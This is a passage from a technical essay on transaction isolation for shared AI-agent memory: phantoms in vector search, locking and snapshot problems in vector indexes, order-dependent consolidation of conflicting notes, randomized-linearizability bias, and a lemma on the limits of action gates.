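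`r1(two best: A=0.82, B=0.79)  w2(C=0.80)  c2  w1(answer)  c1`

If Ana's run searched again, it would get A and C. Ben's run touched neither A nor B, but it changed the result of the search, so C is a phantom. The original result depended on A, on B, and on the absence of any other note scoring above 0.79, so the search in effect read the whole store.

An ordinary search condition is easier to protect. If Ana's run had looked for open tasks about a complaint, the database could check whether a new record matched by reading only that record. Whether C affects her actual search depends on her query and on the score of her second-best match. Any new record may be a phantom until its score is computed.

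Locking only the returned notes, A and B, would protect them from edits but would miss C. Locking the whole store would catch C and every other change to the store. PostgreSQL's *Index Locking Considerations* describes a lock of this kind. If an index type doesn't support finer locks, a search inside a serializable transaction puts a predicate lock on the full index. An insertion into that index by any concurrent serializable transaction then counts as a read-write conflict. The lock doesn't block other transactions, but PostgreSQL may cancel a transaction if the conflicts form a dangerous pattern.

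Agents would easily produce that pattern. If Ana's and Ben's runs overlap, and each searches the store and then adds a note in its own transaction, each reads an index that the other changes. This creates a read-write arrow in each direction, and PostgreSQL would have to cancel one of the transactions even if Ana's note was about refunds and Ben's was about parking.

Locking partitions falls between these two extremes. Cockroach Labs' *Real-Time Indexing for Billions of Vectors* (2025) describes an index that groups similar vectors into partitions of dozens to hundreds. A search compares the query with the average of each partition and opens only the closest partitions. If Ana's run locked only the partitions it had opened, Ben could add his note about parking without a conflict. A new note about refunds that scored only 0.60 might still land in a locked partition and cause a false alarm.

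The index also splits partitions in the background when they grow too large, and some vectors may end up closer to a neighbouring partition. The same search can then return different notes even though nobody has changed any. To prevent that, Ana's run would also have to protect the averages that guided its search.

Vector indexes already use locks, but only to keep the index intact during an insertion. In *PrairieFire* (2026), an insertion locks the target partition, adds the vector, and then records the vector's location under a second lock. Vectors share these second locks, so a billion vectors need only about 100,000 of them. To exclude phantoms, an agent would have to keep its partitions locked until it committed, perhaps minutes later.

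A more precise test seems possible, although this is an inference from how such searches work, not a published design. For each running search, the database could store the query and the lowest score it returned. When another run commits a note, the database would score the note against each stored query and register a conflict only if the score was high enough to enter the results. C would register a conflict at 0.80, but the parking note would not. With a hundred running searches, each new note would need a hundred comparisons, which take very little computation compared with generating text.

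A rough calculation shows how much this could save. Suppose the store holds N notes, a search returns the best k, and m new notes arrive during generation. If new notes are no more relevant to the query than old ones, the chance that at least one enters the results is approximately:

`1 − (N / (N + m))^k`

If a store holds 10,000 notes, a search returns five of them and 20 new notes arrive, the chance of a conflict is about 1%, whereas a lock on the whole store would register a conflict every time. Colleagues working on the same problem would conflict more often, because their new notes are more likely to match each other's searches.

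| What the database protects | Does it catch C? | Does an unrelated new note cause a conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| The returned notes | No | No |
| The whole store | Yes | Always |
| The partitions searched | Yes, if C lands in one of them | Only if it lands in one of them |
| The query and the lowest returned score | Yes, if the search is exact | No |

If C lands in a partition that the search didn't open, a repeated search will also miss it, as long as the partitions stay the same. Whether C counts as a phantom depends on whether we define the read as the true best matches or as whatever the index returns.

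Cockroach Labs also offers a separate index tree for each user, so that one user's insertions don't touch the partitions another user searches. This avoids conflicts between users because they no longer share notes. One tree per team would let colleagues share notes, but would also bring back conflicts between them.

### Searching an old version of a vector index

Snapshots let a long transaction reread what it saw at the start, but a vector index can prevent this. The database blogger kernelmaker worked through an example for pgvector, a PostgreSQL extension. The example uses HNSW, a type of index that links each vector to some of its near neighbours and searches by following the links.

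Suppose a transaction finds note D by following a link from note T. Another transaction then inserts note B close to T. T's list of neighbours is full, so the index removes D from the list to make room for B. When the first transaction repeats its search, PostgreSQL correctly hides B, because B is newer than the snapshot. But the search may no longer reach D, which was there all along, because PostgreSQL keeps old versions of the rows but not of the links in the index.

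kernelmaker reached this conclusion by reading code and had not tested it. Some readers replied that HNSW is approximate anyway, so users cannot expect identical results. That is a fair answer for someone browsing photographs. It is less satisfactory for a protocol that repeats a search at commit to find out whether anything relevant has changed, because the result could change when no relevant note had.

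Other databases keep enough history to avoid the problem. *TigerVector* (2025) stamps every committed change to a vector with a transaction number. To answer a query, the system searches a fixed snapshot of the index, compares the query directly with the vectors changed since that snapshot, and combines the results. It deletes an old snapshot only once the replacement is visible to all running transactions.

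Oracle's *HNSW Index Architecture* describes a similar combination. A private journal holds the vectors that an unfinished transaction has added or deleted, and a shared journal holds committed changes. Early releases avoided the difficulty by forbidding changes to any table with an HNSW index, according to Oracle's *Vector Indexes*. In the newer design, each query's results match its snapshot, but a query can fail if its snapshot is older than the current graph. An agent that kept one snapshot through several minutes of generation would be more likely to hit this failure than an ordinary query.

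Even a perfect snapshot doesn't prevent the phantom, because Ana's run would keep reading A and B while Ben's run added C. To guarantee a serial order, the database must also detect when an insertion would have changed the result of an earlier search.

### Merging two conventions in both orders

Consolidation makes the order of runs matter in a way that serializability permits. Suppose Ana plans warehouse space and tells the agent that weekly sales should include returned goods, which have to be stored somewhere. Ben works in finance and says that weekly sales should leave them out. After each request, a model merges the new convention into the team's note and treats the latest statement as a correction:

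`r1(note=none)  w1(note=include)  c1  r2(note=include)  w2(note=leave out)  c2`

| Serial order | Team note afterwards | Who gets the wrong figure next week |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, then Ben | "Weekly sales leave out returned goods." | Ana |
| Ben, then Ana | "Weekly sales include returned goods." | Ben |

The example is constructed, but it agrees with the MemForm experiment that Lin and colleagues review, in which the order of consolidation affected an agent's later behaviour. Both orders in the example are serial, so a serializable database may produce either. Concurrency control can even decide the outcome by accident. If the two runs overlap under optimistic validation, the one that tries to commit second fails its check and retries. This puts it last in the serial order, so its convention is kept.

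The model could have written that warehouse planning includes returned goods and finance leaves them out. That note would suit both users, whichever came first. To write it, the model would need information about which department each convention belonged to, and agents often lose this kind of information about scope.

Wang identifies four strategies that memory systems use when facts contradict each other, each of which treats order differently. In the example of Alice's medicine, one record lists penicillin and a later one lists amoxicillin:

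- **Last writer wins** keeps amoxicillin because it arrived later.
- **Evidence weighting** keeps the record with the higher confidence score, and uses time and an identifier to break ties.
- **Awaiting confirmation** leaves the choice to someone such as a clinician.
- **A rule for each case** applies a stored policy, such as a hospital's list of approved medicines.

Evidence weighting picks the highest-scoring record, so if the scores stay the same, the order of arrival matters only when there is a tie. The users' conventions can still conflict. If the system gives Ben's convention a confidence of 0.9 and Ana's 0.8, Ben's wins in either order, and Ana gets the wrong figure every time.

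These strategies also depend on detecting the contradiction, which Wang's system does by comparing fields. It treats two facts as contradictory if they have the same subject and attribute, different values, and overlapping periods of validity. Free text has no such fields until somebody extracts them. The system also copies the losing fact to an audit row, which ordinary searches skip. A colleague could then find the note's earlier, opposite claim and restore it.

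### Operations that can run in any order

Some updates don't need an order because they commute, which means they give the same result whichever runs first. In the first history of a lost update, T1 was meant to add 30 to x and T2 to add 20. If each transaction stores an instruction to add its amount, instead of a total it worked out earlier, x ends at 150 in either order.

Conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs) build on this idea. They are counters, sets and similar structures with merge rules designed so that separate copies end up the same after receiving the same updates. *CoAgent* argues that CRDTs have limited use for agents, because most business logic doesn't commute and CRDTs can't protect a rule that spans several items. The uncovered Friday is an example of the second problem, since the two absences merge without conflict.

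Adding notes to a set commutes. If the store keeps "Ana: include returned goods" and "Ben: leave out returned goods" as separate entries, it ends with the same two entries regardless of who wrote first. The entries still conflict, but the agent can see the conflict and who wrote each entry when it reads them, and can ask which convention applies. This is a good reason to keep the original statements even after consolidation.

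Edits to prose rarely commute. Suppose the note says "Send the report on Monday", Ana changes Monday to Tuesday, and Ben changes it to Friday. A data type for shared text can guarantee that everyone ends up with the same text, but that text may be "Send the report on TuesdayFriday". Git, which merges text line by line, would flag this conflict because both edits are on the same line. But *CoAgent* points out that this kind of merging catches only textual conflicts, so code can merge cleanly and then fail to compile. Likewise, two contradictory sentences on separate lines of a team note would merge without a warning.

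*CoAgent* also separates blind writes, which replace a value whatever it was, from writes that build on the existing value. Repeating a blind write is safe, but repeating a request to create an entry makes two entries. Consolidation builds on the existing text, and repeating it may shorten or reword the note again. In He and Yu's protocol, a registered proof that two operations commute can remove the arrow between them from the precedence graph. Such a proof is easy to write for two additions, but for two language model calls it would have to show that every possible rewrite leads to an acceptable note in either order.

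### When one rewrite breaks a rule on its own

A serial order preserves a rule, such as a minimum balance, only if each transaction preserves it when run alone. Programmers can check the code of a bank transfer for this in advance, but they can't be sure that a model rewriting prose will preserve a rule. Suppose the team's note on clients includes "Never send a price to Orchard Foods before Maria has approved it". During consolidation, a model shortens the section to "Maria approves prices". The shorter note omits the ban, so the agent that reads it in the next run sends the price while Maria is still deciding. The runs never overlapped, so no isolation level could have prevented the error.

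Models do make changes of this kind, as the overbroad notes in the experiment by Liang and colleagues showed. In a shared store, small failures can also accumulate. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of dropping a particular condition, independently of the others, the chance that the condition survives 100 rewrites is:

`0.99^100 = 0.37`

The 1% figure is made up, and real errors would probably cluster in certain kinds of sentence. But the direction of the effect is realistic, because a later rewrite can't restore a condition that is missing from its input.

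The obvious remedy is to store the rule as a structured field instead of prose. A program can check a field such as "approval required: Maria" before every price goes out, and refuse any update that removes the field. He and Yu's gate runs this kind of check before it carries out an operation. A developer could also keep rules in a store that the consolidating agent can read but not change. Both methods protect only rules that someone has recognised as rules.

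### Deciding whether two notes mean the same thing

Serializability requires a concurrent run to be equivalent to a serial one, so it needs a definition of when two results are the same. *CoAgent* sets two conditions. Every agent must see what it would have seen at its place in the serial order, and every object must end in the state that order would have produced. The second condition is easy to check for account balances but harder to check for sentences, because one run may leave "Back up before each release" and another "Before releasing, make a backup", and a team would accept either even though the texts differ.

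A tester who compares finished notes has to decide when two notes are equivalent. Conflict serializability avoids this question by checking only the order of reads and writes. Requiring identical text would reject harmless rewording, but a looser standard has its own difficulties. This argument is an inference from what equivalence has to do in a proof of serializability, not a published result.

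The first requirement is that the relation be transitive, so if one text is equivalent to a second and the second to a third, the first must be equivalent to the third. Judgments of meaning aren't reliably transitive. A reviewer might accept replacing "release on Friday afternoon" with "release late on Friday", and later accept replacing that with "release on Friday night", but nobody would have accepted changing "afternoon" to "night" in one step.

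Equivalent notes must also lead to equivalent results later. An agent might read "Back up before each release" as an order and a gentler version as a suggestion, and so make a backup in only one case. The safest definition would therefore count two notes as equivalent only if the agent would treat every future request the same way under both. That is as hard to test as noninterference, because a test can cover only a sample of the requests. Equivalence also depends on how the notes will be used. "Sales fell by about a tenth" and "sales fell by 9.6%" may be equivalent for planning a meeting but not for filing accounts.

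A person could judge the important cases, but probably not every rewrite. A model could judge every rewrite, but with the inconsistency Wang measured when systems queried a model again about the same contradiction. To reuse verdicts safely, the system stores each one under a key made from the facts given to the judge and the judge's settings, including the prompt, model and random seed.

A changed verdict is then a non-repeatable read of the saved record, which snapshot isolation excludes. If two runs both find no verdict and both ask the judge, the result is a phantom, which serializability excludes. Wang proves that, within his model of such histories, saving verdicts this way is necessary for consistent replay. Saving a verdict makes it stable even if it is wrong. The key also includes the model, so upgrading the model can reopen a question that the old verdict had settled.

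### Random output and the order of runs

Khan assumes that generation is deterministic, so what an agent writes depends only on what it read and which tools it could see. But deployed models can produce different answers to the same prompt. Khan acknowledges this and points out that some systems approximate determinism by recording each result and replaying it after a failure.

Most of Khan's results don't need the assumption that the model is deterministic. The proofs about detecting and preventing anomalies allow a run to write any value, so they hold for random output too. The assumption matters only for determining what a stale read caused. Suppose Ana's run read an old date and wrote a plan. With a deterministic model, one could work out what the run would have written with the new date. With a random one, the run might have written the same plan with the new date, or a different plan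 with the old date. Khan treats a random system as producing many possible histories that can each be classified separately.

Classifying histories one by one reveals little about how often each occurs. Golab, Higham and Woelfel (2011), in *Linearizable Implementations Do Not Suffice for Randomized Distributed Computation*, showed that this gap can cause serious problems. They studied shared objects such as registers, which hold one value. An atomic register performs each read or write in a single instant. A linearizable register takes several smaller steps, but its results always match some order in which each operation happened at one instant between its start and its end. Programmers had commonly assumed that they could replace atomic objects with linearizable ones without changing a program's behavior.

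In one example, a register holds 1. A writer stores 2, tosses a fair coin that gives 0 or 2, and stores the result. A reader reads the register once. An adversary chooses the timing and wants the reader to get a low value.

With an atomic register, the best average the adversary can achieve is 1. A read before both writes gives 1, and a read after both gives 0 or 2, which also averages 1. Waiting to see the coin doesn't help, because by then the register already holds 2, and if the coin gives 2, the adversary can no longer get the original 1.

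Golab and colleagues then replace the atomic register with a known linearizable one, built from a row of bits numbered 0 to 2. The lowest bit that is on gives the value. To write, a process turns on the bit for the new value and then turns off all the lower ones. To read, it looks upwards for the first bit that is on, and then checks back downwards in case a lower one has come on. The adversary can now arrange the following:

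1. The reader looks upwards, finds bit 0 off and bit 1 on, and pauses.
2. The writer stores 2, tosses the coin and stores the result.
3. The reader checks bit 0 again. If the coin gave 0, the bit is on and the reader returns 0. If the coin gave 2, the bit is off and the reader returns 1.

The average is now 1/2. Each outcome is legitimate by itself, since a read after both writes would return 0 and a read before both would return 1. But the read's place in the order depends on the coin. The adversary doesn't have to watch the coin, because the same timing works for both results.

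Golab and colleagues define a stricter condition, strong linearizability, under which an adversary that immediately sees every coin toss gains nothing from the replacement. They prove that no equally general condition exists for a weaker adversary that can't intervene between a toss and the same process's next operation on a shared object.

The theorem's reasoning carries over to agent memories. Even if every history matches some serial order, the choice of order can depend on random events, and this can change how often each outcome occurs. But the theorem is about shared objects and a hostile scheduler, so it doesn't directly prove anything about databases or language models, or show that serializable agent memories give biased results in practice.

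An agent's answers take different amounts of time to generate, so no adversary is needed. Suppose Ben asks the agent whether the team may use a new supplier. Half the time it approves in one sentence after 10 seconds, and half the time it refuses with a page of reasons after 60 seconds. Ana's run starts 30 seconds after Ben's, reads any decision already in the memory, and finishes quickly.

| How the runs execute | Ana reads an approval | Ana reads a refusal | Ana finds no decision |
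|---|---|---|---|
| Ben always first | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Ana always first | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Overlapping, with the timing above | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Every overlapping history is serializable. In the equivalent serial order, Ben's run comes first when the agent approves, and Ana's comes first when it refuses. No order chosen in advance, even by coin toss, could produce the third row, because refusals would then be as common as approvals. A developer who tested the agent one request at a time would expect Ana to see refusals as often as approvals, but with this timing she never sees a refusal.

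Retries can create a similar bias. Suppose an agent is equally likely to write a short answer, which takes one minute, or a careful one, which takes five. Other users' changes force it to start again at an average rate of 0.2 per minute, at random moments. A short attempt commits with probability exp(−0.2), or 82%, and a long one with probability exp(−1), or 37%. If the agent generates a fresh answer after each failure, 69% of the committed answers will be short:

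`0.82 / (0.82 + 0.37) = 0.69`

This behavior is correct by database standards, because the system aborted only runs whose inputs had changed. The figures are invented and the size of the effect would vary, but the effect should appear whenever longer answers are more likely to encounter a conflict. Fixing the order before generation begins, as *CoAgent*'s protocol does, would remove the first bias if every agent handled its notifications correctly. Validating only a short final transaction would reduce the second bias.

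### When a gate cannot tell two cases apart

He and Yu prove a limit that applies to every gate, meaning the software that decides whether to accept an agent's action. They call two histories observationally equivalent if the gate receives the same information in the same order in both, whatever random choices it makes. That information includes messages, clock readings and the database's replies.

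Suppose two histories are equivalent in this sense, but a proposed action is valid in history α and invalid in history β. The lemma states that no protocol can both avoid every error and have some chance of committing the action when it is valid. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the gate has some chance of committing the action in α. Then there is at least one sequence of its random choices, r, for which it commits.
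2. Run the gate on β with the same r. It receives the same information and makes the same random choices, so it commits there too.
3. The action is invalid in β, so the gate has made an error.

The gate can avoid the error only by never committing in either history, which makes it useless. Accepting actions at random doesn't help, because a gate that accepts 10% of the time in α also accepts 10% of the time in β. If 30% of such cases are invalid, then 30% of the actions it accepts will be invalid, however few it accepts.

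A stored sentence can put an agent in this position. Suppose the memory contains "Weekly sales leave out returned goods" and lists Ben as the author, but nobody recorded whom the sentence was for. In α, Ben was passing on a rule that the whole team had agreed. In β, he was describing how he likes his own reports. The words, version number, date and author are the same in both. When Carla asks for weekly sales, a gate has to decide whether her agent may use the sentence.

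By He and Yu's lemma, a gate that never misapplies the sentence must always withhold it, so the team loses a rule it had agreed on. A serial order doesn't help, because the order is the same in both histories. A better model given only the same material doesn't help either. Its guess from the wording may usually be right if most such sentences are team rules, but the guess will be the same when Ben meant only himself. The lemma explains why a stricter rule about histories could not repair the "last year" example.

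The agent can tell the two cases apart only by using information that differs between them. Ben's name isn't enough, because he is the author in both. The original conversation may be enough if he said "we agreed" or "for my reports", which is another reason to keep it. The agent could also ask Ben when it stores the sentence, or ask Carla when it is about to use it. But if Ben never considered whether his colleagues count sales differently, even a complete transcript may not contain the answer.

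He and Yu conclude that a gate should refuse whenever its decision depends on something it can't verify. That rule suits purchases and payments, for which they designed it. In a team's memory, it would withhold most notes written before anyone recorded scopes. The lemma rules out only perfect safety, so a service can accept some errors and set the limit by how much harm an error would do. It might let an unlabelled note about date formats through and ask a person before relying on an unlabelled note about refunds.
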